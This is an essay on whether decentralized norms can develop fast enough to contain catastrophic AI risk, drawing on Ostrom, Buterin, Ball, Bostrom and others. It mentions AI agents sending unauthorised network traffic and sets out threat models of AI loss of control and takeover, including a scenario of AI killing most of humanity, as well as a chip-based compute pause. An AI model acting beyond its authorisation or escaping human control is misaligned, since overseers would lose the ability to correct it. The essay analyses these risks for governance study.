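# Can decentralized norms develop fast enough to contain catastrophic AI risk?

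## How norms evolve without a central authority, and why speed matters

In decentralized norm evolution, shared rules of conduct develop as many actors try rules, observe the results and copy each other, with no single authority imposing the outcome. Table manners, commercial customs and much professional practice developed this way. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea is that developers, states, insurers, auditors and professional communities can work out together how to build and release powerful systems safely, keeping the rules that work and dropping those that fail. It appeals to people who don't trust any single actor to control the technology, including supporters of defensive acceleration (d/acc), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence and spread power.

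Learning by trial and error works, though, only if people can recover from the errors. A bad rule does some damage, somebody notices, and people change the rule before the damage becomes too great. Some of the harms that researchers fear from advanced AI might not leave that chance, and AI capabilities change faster than most institutions do. Decentralized norms would therefore have to form before such harms occur.

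### Norms, laws and treaties

A norm is a rule of conduct, whether or not it is law, that actors follow because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches. Economists have mostly studied the expectation that others will follow. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, calls norms self-enforcing because people want to keep to them as long as they expect everyone else to. He traces the idea to David Hume, who in 1739 described two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Political scientists put more weight on objections to breaches. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and add that observers recognise a breach by the disapproval it draws.

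How much the objection matters depends on what the norm requires people to do. In a dictionary entry on the subject, Young gives the example of which hand to extend in greeting. Nobody has to punish people who offer the wrong hand, because the fumbled handshake is enough to discourage them. Norms that go against a person's immediate interest need more support, which Young says comes from the prospect of disapproval, ostracism or lost status. Most AI safety norms are of this second kind. A company that holds back a model to finish testing it may lose sales to a rival that does not, so it has a commercial reason to follow the norm only if skipping the tests would hurt it too. A norm can also be harmful and still fit the definition, as duelling and foot binding did.

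A law is a rule that a state adopts through a recognised procedure and enforces through officials and courts. A treaty is a written agreement between states, binding under international law on those that join it. Either can overlap with a norm. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is both a law and a norm, as Setman and Kelly (2020) observe, while rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation work without any legal code. A statute that everybody ignores is not a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that lawmakers can amend a law on purpose, but there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose. This difference directly affects speed, because a parliament can set the date a new rule takes effect and nobody can do that for a norm.

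A norm can put pressure on a government that has not signed the treaty recording it, even before the norm changes what that government does. The United States refused to support the 1997 Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel land mines and insisted on keeping mines in South Korea, but it kept explaining why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations as evidence that American officials recognised the new norm, since otherwise they would have had nothing to justify. An AI company that publishes its reasons for skipping a safety test has likewise acknowledged a norm without following it.

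AI already has many rule-makers. In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision-makers govern one problem while taking account of each other. The idea owes much to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the highest current capability, because the chain from model to computing power to application to deployment crosses borders and no organisation holds all of it. Polycentric governance concerns who decides, while norm evolution concerns how the rules change, so one can exist without the other. For example, twenty regulators who never compare results can decide independently without learning from each other.

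### The loop, and an example from the orchards

Norm evolution without a central authority can be set out as a loop of five steps:

1. Actors try different rules.
2. The results become visible, including to people who did not try the rule themselves.
3. People recognise that one rule does better than the others.
4. Other actors copy it.
5. Breaches begin to cost something, such as customers, insurance cover or reputation.

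Then someone tries a variation and the cycle repeats. In AI, the cycle might begin with several companies using different tests before releasing a model. An incident would show that one set of tests missed a danger, other companies would adopt the better set, and eventually insurers would refuse to cover developers that didn't use it.

A case from American farming illustrates this. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States has regulated risky technologies, describes how fruit growers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. The growers were sceptical at first, but they had good reason to listen because they needed bees to pollinate their crops. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s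 agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming, and growers quickly did so. Morone and Woodhouse mention no penalty for spraying early, but a grower who did it would have been killing the insects his own harvest relied on.

The learning cycle is the time from a failure or warning to a changed rule that most relevant actors follow. In the orchards it took about twenty years. Most of that time seems to have passed between the first complaints and the experts' advice, since beekeepers noticed the problem early and growers copied the solution quickly. This was an easy case because the injured party was nearby, the test needed only a net and a tree, and the growers had a stake in the answer. When any of these conditions is missing, the cycle can stall at a different step. For example, a company that hides an accident keeps its rivals from learning from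 it.

### Which dangers, and why some may be irreversible

Three AI dangers matter most here. Loss of control means AI systems act in ways their operators can no longer stop or correct. In an AI-enabled biological attack, AI helps people make or spread a pathogen when they could not have done so unaided. An AI-enabled cyberattack at scale would use automated systems to break into many targets at once, possibly including power grids, hospitals and payment networks.

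A catastrophe is irreversible if the affected society can no longer correct the mistake afterwards, as with extinction or permanent loss of control. This doesn't depend only on size. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for weeks could kill a great many people and still leave engineers, courts and voters able to change the rules. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and after a permanent loss of control, people might understand it fully but have no power to correct it. A biological attack could be reversible or irreversible in this sense, depending on how far the pathogen spread and how many people it killed.

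An action can also be irreversible long before any catastrophe happens. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies, even if someone later discovers a dangerous capability in that model. The developer can still withhold its next model.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an expert group with Chinese and British co-leads, uses a looser standard. It counts risks as catastrophic and existential if their major consequences would be widespread and difficult to reverse, and it lists loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities among them. The report also says that the conditions that could trigger such events remain poorly understood. Despite this uncertainty, anyone who relies on trial and error still has to explain how a society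 would learn to avoid an irreversible catastrophe without going through one, even if they think such a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Three conditions for learning in time

Morone and Woodhouse gave several reasons why trial and error struggles with environmental hazards. Mistakes can affect very large areas, some consequences cannot be undone, evidence of harm may take decades to appear, and the number of possible hazards makes it hard to monitor them all. Together with the pace of AI, these concerns lead to three conditions that decentralized learning has to meet.

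Failures must be survivable in the sense that smaller, informative ones come before a final one and people act on them. These may be near misses, which could have caused the feared harm but did not, or warning shots, which cause survivable harm and reveal a larger danger. If the final failure could come without these smaller failures, people have to learn in other ways, such as by running deliberate tests or reasoning about how a system might fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that when nobody can reverse a decision, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand.

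Failures must also be visible, and people must interpret them correctly. The same pesticides that killed the bees were building up in the soil. Some farmers and experts warned about this, one of them in print in 1891, but at the time growers saw a larger crop. By the 1920s some orchard soils held arsenic at up to 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. Growers had learned about the harm to bees decades before they learned about the harm to soil. People can also misread a failure they see. When livestock fell ill and died, farmers complained about the sprays, but the investigated cases appear to have come from careless use or wrong labels, according to Morone and Woodhouse. AI failures can also take time to interpret. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (systems that carry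 out long tasks with little supervision). Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Finally, the learning cycle must be shorter than the time in which the danger changes. It helps to split the cycle into its parts. Write L for its length:

L = time to notice + time to interpret + time to settle on a better rule + time for most actors to adopt it

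Norms can keep up only if L < D, where D is the time it takes the danger to change enough to make the old lesson misleading. For example, a rule written for a chatbot that answers questions may not help with an agent that runs programs unattended for hours. Suppose that AI systems change in some important way every twelve months, and that companies need eighteen months to notice and understand a certain kind of failure. Even if they all then adopt the right rule within a week, it arrives too late. Faster copying cannot make up for slow diagnosis, or faster diagnosis for slow copying.

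Waiting for better knowledge can also make a technology harder to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes a tension that scholars have recognised since the 1970s: managing a technology's risks takes both knowledge of the risks and the capacity to control them, and innovation tends to make the conditions for one conflict with the conditions for the other. Early on, a government could change course easily but does not know what change is needed. Later it may know, but by then companies have built products on the technology, customers rely on it, and investors expect a return. D can therefore run out either because the danger has changed or because the people who could have responded have lost the means to do so.

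The main alternatives to decentralized learning are a dominant state or company, which could use its control of the technology to impose rules on everyone else, and a binding treaty with inspections and penalties. Either might get rules adopted faster, but officials would still have to find out which rules work, and their mistakes could apply everywhere at once.

### What each kind of evidence can show

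No single method tests all three conditions. An argument can establish what follows from its premises, such as that a society cannot learn from a failure that destroys it, but not how long a process takes. Mathematical models can show how fast norms change and what that speed depends on, such as how many neighbours each actor watches, but they measure time in rounds of play. Converting rounds into months requires assuming how often real actors revise their rules, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

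Laboratory experiments can show cause and effect because researchers can change one thing at a time. For example, they can vary the risk of a shared loss between otherwise identical groups and compare how they behave. But the participants play for modest sums, for about an hour, and are in no danger. Field studies examine organizations with lives at stake, but without that control. Young notes that it is difficult to identify the effect of a norm in field data, because of spurious correlation and because several kinds of feedback operate at once. Two hospitals with the same safety routine may have copied each other, or they may both have been responding to the same insurer.

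Historical cases are important evidence about speed because they show how many years each learning cycle took, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Morone and Woodhouse built their book around the question of whether a country that has used dangerous technologies for decades without a catastrophe was skilful or lucky. Comparing these cases with AI is also difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older control mechanisms, from referees to bank capital ratios, and caution that all of them were designed for something slower than frontier AI, within one country, and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

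The record of AI norm-making since 2023 covers the technology and actors in question, so using it doesn't require an analogy. But the record is short, and much of it consists of what companies have chosen to publish about themselves. It provides better evidence of how quickly developers copied a rule from one another than of whether the rule would hold under pressure. Like the historical record, it also includes only dangers that societies survived. The worst irreversible catastrophes would leave no one to study them, so the available cases will tend to make learning look more dependable than it is.

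## The argument that many independent actors learn better than one

People who favour decentralized learning point out that nobody knows in advance which safety rules will work, and argue that a single authority is badly placed to find out because it sees problems from a distance.

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) gives Canada's northern cod fishery as an example. After the cod nearly collapsed, Canada took exclusive control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977. During the 1980s government scientists believed that the stock was recovering, but they had tuned their estimates to catches from offshore boats and had treated several distinct populations as one. Officials relied on those estimates to set generous catch limits, license more fishers and subsidise new boats. Inshore fishers were meanwhile catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted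 the estimates, but they did not set the limits. Years later the stock collapsed, and the government banned cod fishing altogether.

One failure by one government doesn't show that many actors do better in general. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) summarises some comparative evidence from studies of policing by Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. They compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to residents. But a bad police department mostly harms its own district, which is not true of a developer that loses control of an AI system.

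### Watching neighbours and punishing lightly

Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as pastures, forests and irrigation canals, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, looked for what the longest-lasting user-run systems had in common and found eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
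2. The rules fit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small organisations sit inside larger ones, each with its own tasks.

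She called the list speculative and declined to say that all eight principles were necessary. The principles on monitoring and penalties matter most here because they explain how people can enforce a rule on each other without a central authority.

Farmers near Valencia in Spain take canal water in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn is coming waits near the canal, because he misses his turn if his gate is closed when the water arrives. While he waits, he can monitor the farmer ahead of him with almost no extra effort. Most farmers are willing to follow the rules as long as most others do, so each wants to know whether the others are cheating. Ostrom borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for this, meaning that people choose to comply but would face a penalty if caught breaking the rules.

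Violations seem to have been rare even though the penalties were small. Books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486 from Castellón, a similar irrigation system. Ostrom estimates that its roughly 1,000 households had about 25,000 chances a year to take water out of turn, while only about 200 cases of illegal taking were recorded, a rate of 0.8%. The guards surely missed some, but even four times that rate would be low. Most fines were a few pennies or less, and two thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer with a dying crop would have caused resentment. With a light fine, he still learned that people had noticed, and everyone else could see that the rule was in force.

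Repeat offenders faced heavier penalties. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom describes, patrols on horseback settled minor offences for some cash and sake, but a village could go as far as banishing someone. Breaches could also show that a rule was wrong. A patrolman in the village of Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village fined them, but let them pay by donating to the school.

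Graduated sanctions work only if the community survives the first breach. An irrigator who steals a turn at the canal deprives a neighbour of some water, and the others can punish the thief afterwards. But if each of Castellón's 200 recorded thefts had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the canal for good, the town would have had about an 18% chance of losing it in a single year, even with 99.2% compliance. For the most dangerous practices in AI, a light first penalty would come too late, so a norm would have to prevent the first breach as well as discourage repeats.

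The communities Ostrom studied also had time to learn. Farmers could spot a theft the same day, and in Valencia a water court heard disputes every Thursday. The conditions the rules dealt with changed far more slowly. Eighty-four Valencian irrigators wrote down their regulations in 1435, and when Ostrom wrote, farmers on those canals had been meeting to revise their rules for at least 550 years. In the terms used earlier, L was often a matter of weeks and D a matter of generations.

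Dietz and colleagues, including Ostrom, made this limit explicit. They compare governing a shared resource to a "coevolutionary race" between rules and the conditions they were made for, and report that locally evolved institutions have lasted for centuries but often fail when change is rapid. They say governance is easier when people can monitor the resource cheaply, technology and society change at a moderate rate, and users meet often, can keep outsiders out, and support enforcement. Frontier AI has few developers, so regular contact between them is possible. But the technology is changing rapidly, and keeping newcomers out gets harder as older capabilities become cheaper.

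### Acting before a treaty

The 2010 paper extended the argument from canals to climate change. Ostrom agreed with most analysts that the world needed an enforceable global treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but not that only a treaty could cut them. She expected a treaty to take a long time and warned that doing nothing until then "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". Cities, states and firms could start at once and learn from each other. In 2005, for example, eighteen large cities sent representatives to London to compare policies, and the mayors examined the results of London's new charge for driving into the city centre. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged to cut emissions to at least 5% below their 1990 level.

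This argument gives a strong reason to think action can begin early, since a city can change its building code without waiting for China and the United States to agree. It gives less reason to expect an early solution. Ostrom, who wrote that polycentric systems are "not a panacea", conceded that these efforts had not yet produced a major reduction in global emissions. She also warned that factories could move to countries with weaker rules and that some governments could leave the work to others.

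Two features of climate policy support her argument. Many measures pay for themselves locally, as when a family saves on heating by insulating its house. The benefits also add up, because each tonne of carbon dioxide a city avoids emitting helps regardless of what other cities do. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, since customers prefer a system that reliably does what they ask. But safety measures at different companies may not add up this way. If ten developers could each build a system that escapes control, and nine of them adopt a test that would catch it, the danger from the tenth remains.

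### Comparing results on purpose

The mayors who went to London chose to compare notes, whereas experimentalist governance builds comparison into the system. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, describe an arrangement in which central and local bodies, together with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways to measure progress. PEMANDU's *How Government is Learning to Deliver* (2013), a presentation on public-sector reform, describes the rest of the cycle. Local actors pursue the goals in their own way and report their results for their peers to review. Everyone then uses the reviews to revise the methods and the goals.

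In AI, the shared goal might be that no public model gives a novice meaningful help in making a pathogen. One company might remove dangerous biology from its training data, another might filter users' questions, and a third might check the identity of anyone who asks about certain viruses. Each would report how often its safeguard failed on a common set of tests, and specialists from the other companies would examine the results. These specialists might also find that the tests measured the wrong thing and replace them.

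*Experimentalist Governance*, a book chapter, argues that the approach suits problems where nobody can set precise goals and methods in advance, and counts air-traffic safety among the approach's successes. Ditta, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, gives the example of ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research. Its directors treat project goals as provisional, revise them with the researchers, and end projects that keep missing them and can't be fixed. ARPA-E projects produce patents at a higher rate than other research funded by the Department of Energy. That is encouraging evidence about finding good ideas, but a failed energy project costs only money. Charles Sabel and the political scientist David Victor have made a similar case for climate policy, and Diplomatic Courier's *Governance for a Healthy Economy* traces their argument to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone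 layer.

Companies may have good reasons not to take part, because an honest report of a failed safeguard can help rivals and attract lawsuits. Experimentalists answer with what they call a penalty default, a regime that takes effect if the parties refuse to cooperate and leaves them with much less control over their fate. For instance, a legislature could tell developers that a government office will have to approve every new model unless they agree within a year on a system for sharing incident reports. The companies would then have a reason to cooperate even if they disliked each other and the goal.

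Experimentalism has no guaranteed speed. Its pace depends heavily on the interval between reviews, since many months may pass before anyone has to act on a lesson from a yearly review. The penalty must also be ready and believable before the danger arrives, which usually takes a government or a court. So although many actors search for good rules, the method relies on a central authority to keep them searching.

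### Trial and error, and trial without error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more sceptical of central authorities. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called trial without error, the principle that nobody should try anything new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. He thought such proof was usually impossible. He also argued that the same technologies often bring both danger and safety, as when a vaccine protects millions of people and injures a few. A society that forbids risky trials therefore gives up safety benefits it has not yet discovered.

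Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular harms and preventing them. Resilience is the ability to cope with and recover from harms that nobody predicted, which depends on general resources such as knowledge, wealth and flexible organisations. A city that spends its whole safety budget on flood walls is well prepared for floods but not for an epidemic, while spending on trained medical staff and spare hospital beds would help in either case. He accepted that anticipation is better when experts can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it, but thought this was true less often than regulators supposed.

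On speed, he claims that many small trials reveal mistakes early, while the mistakes are still small. This holds only if a small trial resembles the large one that follows. A drug trial on a few hundred people can find a common side effect before millions take the drug. But a test on a weak AI model may reveal nothing about a danger that appears only in a stronger one, and then the first informative trial is already a large one.

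Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly favour resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that new methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because professionals and regulators demand evidence first. In a follow-up later that year, they explained that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant or predictable.

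Slow adoption would give norms time to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose centring policy on non-proliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI. They consider it hard to enforce and worry that it would leave AI under the control of a few actors, so that one failure could do great damage. They would rather strengthen the defences of the people and institutions that AI might harm.

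Their argument about time is stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system gives doctors ten years to learn how it fails. But a developer can use a new model internally on the day training ends, and a criminal doesn't need an organisation's approval to use one. Slow adoption by ordinary organisations therefore protects less against loss of control or deliberate misuse than against accidents at work. For the first two dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends more on whether defences can improve quickly enough.

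### Defences that work without a protector

Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) is a programme for building such defences, including clean indoor air, vaccines that many laboratories can make, and secure software. He argues that easy defence supports political freedom because people who can protect themselves don't need a strong protector, who may then stay in power for good. Where attack is easy, people must either turn to such a protector or live with constant danger.

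He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Offices and homes already filter their air, and within a day of scientists identifying the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months. It dies out even though the other 40% don't take part, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. This makes d/acc more tolerant of non-compliance than a norm among AI developers, where one company ignoring the rule might be enough to cause the disaster. Good defences also make more failures survivable, so people have more chances to learn from them.

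Buterin opposes putting one authority in charge of safety because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid-19. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous, which he says may have caused the pandemic, although its origin remains disputed. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also believes that compulsory vaccination and distancing caused a political backlash that could last for decades. For AI, he thinks armed forces are most likely to cause a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. These examples show that central bodies make serious mistakes, but it would take a comparison like the one between police departments to show that decentralized bodies would have made fewer.

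The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that his programme might be too slow. AI safety researchers told him it might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but some of them expected human-level AI within about three years and far more capable systems three years after that. On that timetable, they said, building defences is not enough, and governments also have to slow dangerous development. In his January 2025 essay, Buterin responds by considering what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the most dangerous systems might be five years away.

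Buterin would begin with liability, which lets people sue over harm done by AI. He prefers to put much of it on users, since they decide what to do with a system, but accepts that many couldn't pay for a catastrophe and that companies which build or offer AI should be liable too. He also suggests making the owners of computers liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to do great harm, so that everyone has a reason to improve security. Liability is faster than rules that require lawmakers to predict the technology. Buterin contrasts it with SB-1047, a Californian bill that covered models costing over $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

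Courts award damages after the harm, however, so liability prevents a first catastrophe only if the prospect of a lawsuit changes behaviour beforehand. That prospect does little to deter a company when the damages would exceed everything it owns, and nothing when the catastrophe would leave no courts to award them.

Buterin later replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI eventually kills most of humanity with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario's leading AI improves enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change. If AI could advance biology that far, he argued, other people could use it to improve air filters, virus detection and treatments. His argument makes the scenario's outcome less certain, but it depends on defenders installing the new technology about as fast as attackers can use theirs. An attacker may need only one laboratory, while a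 country that wants clean indoor air has to equip millions of buildings.

### A pause button for computing power

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In the version he describes in most detail, it would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
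2. Each week the hardware needs three digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. They come from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. If all three bodies sign, all the hardware keeps running. If one refuses, all of it stops.

The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not keep a favoured company or army running while shutting down the rest. Inspectors would check sites at random to make sure the chips were in place. Laptops and other small devices would keep working, which is one reason the target is not 100%.

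Developers could make up for some of a 90% or 99% cut in computing power with better methods. In 2025, the policy researcher Dean Ball put improvements in the efficiency of AI methods at around 400% a year. If that means the same computing power goes four or five times as far each year, and if progress continued at that pace, better methods would cancel out a 90% cut in about a year and a half and a 99% cut in about three years. Progress would probably slow, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Even so, the estimate is consistent with Buterin's view that a pause can only buy time. He expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

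He believes the time would be well spent, because a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He offers no evidence for that ratio, and much of the case for a short pause depends on something like it. The pause would also have to be prepared in advance. Chip designers would have to develop the secure hardware, governments would have to require it, and data centres would have to replace or retire older machines. If dangerous systems were five years away, the preparations could take much of that time.

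This arrangement is hard to call decentralized. The three bodies share the decision to continue, and nobody can use the system to give their own side an advantage, which Buterin considers better than a race in which one country tries to dominate the others. But any one of the bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI in the world, and might threaten to do so to win some other dispute. Governments would also have to force manufacturers to take part. The soft pause is closer to a narrow treaty with a shared off switch than to a norm that spreads by copying. Buterin wants decentralized learning but expects AI to advance quickly, so he proposes a short-lived central control with few powers to give that learning time to work.

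### Competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also looks for a middle course, but through the way companies are regulated. A government would license several private organisations to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met the standards would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. The private organisations would compete, for example by offering different technical standards or ways of checking compliance, and the government could license as many as it saw fit.

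Ball would regulate the company developing AI, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, so that the rules need not change with each new product. One of his main reasons is that he expects ordinary regulators to adapt too slowly, and he notes that developers already update some models almost every week. Several laws and proposals defined dangerous models by thresholds that missed a new generation of "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. Ball also estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Watching the most advanced developers would therefore give society a short preview of what many others will soon be able to do.

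Buterin wants legal liability to push everyone towards better security, while Ball would shield developers from some of it in exchange for meeting standards that someone checks beforehand. Ball's exchange may be a good one if a catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay the damages. But it works only if developers fear lawsuits enough to want the protection, and if the standards improve safety more than the lawsuits would have.

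Competition between the private bodies creates another problem, because developers choose which one to join. They might choose the body that is best at finding dangers, since a serious accident would hurt them too, or they might choose the most lenient one. As a warning, Ostrom cites a study of carbon markets, where consultants certify that projects have reduced emissions. The study examined 93 randomly chosen projects and found that in most cases the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, ignored instructions and spent only a few hours on each case. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards, including government oversight of the private bodies. The government would then have to recognise a lax certifier before its clients caused a disaster, even though Ball's reason for using private bodies is that governments learn too slowly to regulate AI themselves.

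## Learning when one failure may be final

A town that catches someone stealing canal water can fine him and carry on, because the town survives the theft. The main objection to relying on decentralized norms for AI is that some failures would not leave that chance. It has four premises:

1. Some failures of advanced AI would be irreversible.
2. People can learn from a failure by trial and error only if they can still change course afterwards.
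3. People will not learn enough from earlier, survivable failures to prevent the first irreversible one.
4. Norms without a central authority improve mainly by trial and error.

If all four premises are true, people cannot rely on such norms to prevent the worst AI catastrophes. The second is true almost by definition, but the other three are open to dispute.

### Dangers without a second attempt

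In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery, because it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom argues that people cannot manage such risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it.

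He also doubts that existing norms would help much. People learned to handle danger through epidemics, earthquakes, accidents and wars, which have all happened many times. Nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, so people may fear it less than they should. The argument isn't conclusive, because some old habits, such as checking each other's calculations, are useful against dangers of any size.

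Physicists made one such check before the first atomic test, which Bostrom counts as the first existential risk that people created. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had this investigated. The calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the Trinity test of 1945 confirmed this.

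*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a later calculation that went badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. The other form contributed even more, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists were able to correct this mistake afterwards, which would have been impossible after a similar mistake about the atmosphere in 1945.

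Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments gain far stronger powers to prevent it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

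Devastation, in Bostrom's sense, need not be irreversible. It includes the death of 15% of the world's population, after which the survivors could still change their rules, though that might not save them. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Once a few cities had been destroyed, nearly everyone would quickly come to support a norm against making bombs. But attacks would continue even if 99% of people followed the norm, because among the millions able to build a bomb, a few would want to.

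Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the one-shot argument for AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online response, quotes the book's central distinction between Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed. Developers have to design their safeguards Before and depend on them After. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about their chances. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls that in April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

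The first premise has support on both sides of this debate. An alignment researcher who argues against the book in that discussion accepts that AI systems deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) ties the critical try to the first point, if any, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. AI systems with this ability might not use it, so a developer could have only one attempt and still be likely to succeed.

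The fourth premise is too strong. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to start a norm against publishing research on it by persuading his colleagues, years before anyone had built a bomb. Experimentalist governance relies on deliberate tests as well as accidents. But Bostrom points out that Szilard could convince colleagues only by explaining the danger, and each explanation spread the dangerous idea further. Independent actors can use foresight, but they have to agree about a danger that none of them has seen.

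### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Even a small chance of final failure becomes large if people take it often enough. Let hₖ be the chance that learning cycle k ends in a final failure, given that the earlier cycles did not. The chance of surviving n cycles is

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Suppose that from one cycle to the next, growing capabilities multiply the hazard by g, while learning multiplies it by r. If AI systems become twice as dangerous, g is 2. If people learn enough to remove three quarters of the danger, r is 0.25. Each hazard is then the previous one multiplied by gr, so that

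hₖ = h₁ × (gr)ᵏ⁻¹

If gr is below 1, the hazards shrink fast enough that their sum stays bounded over any number of cycles, and the chance of long-run survival levels off above zero. If gr is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero.

The table's three examples all start with a 5% hazard and assume that capabilities double the danger each cycle. These inputs are invented, because nobody has measured h, g or r for AI.

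| Danger that learning removes each cycle | gr | Survival after 5 cycles | Survival after 10 cycles | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 48% | 0% | 0% |

The hazard halves each cycle in the first row, stays at 5% in the second, and grows by half each cycle in the third until failure becomes certain in the ninth cycle. The people in the third row are learning, and they remove a quarter of the danger every cycle. An observer who looked only at their rules would see steady improvement, but the total danger rises because capabilities grow faster than the rules improve.

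A longer learning cycle gives capabilities more time to grow. If the danger doubles every year, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 during a six-month cycle and 2.8 during an eighteen-month one. To keep gr below 1, people have to remove at least 29% of the danger in the short cycle but 65% in the long one. When people learn faster, each lesson can remove a smaller share of the danger. Slowing down capabilities would also help, which is the reasoning behind Buterin's soft pause.

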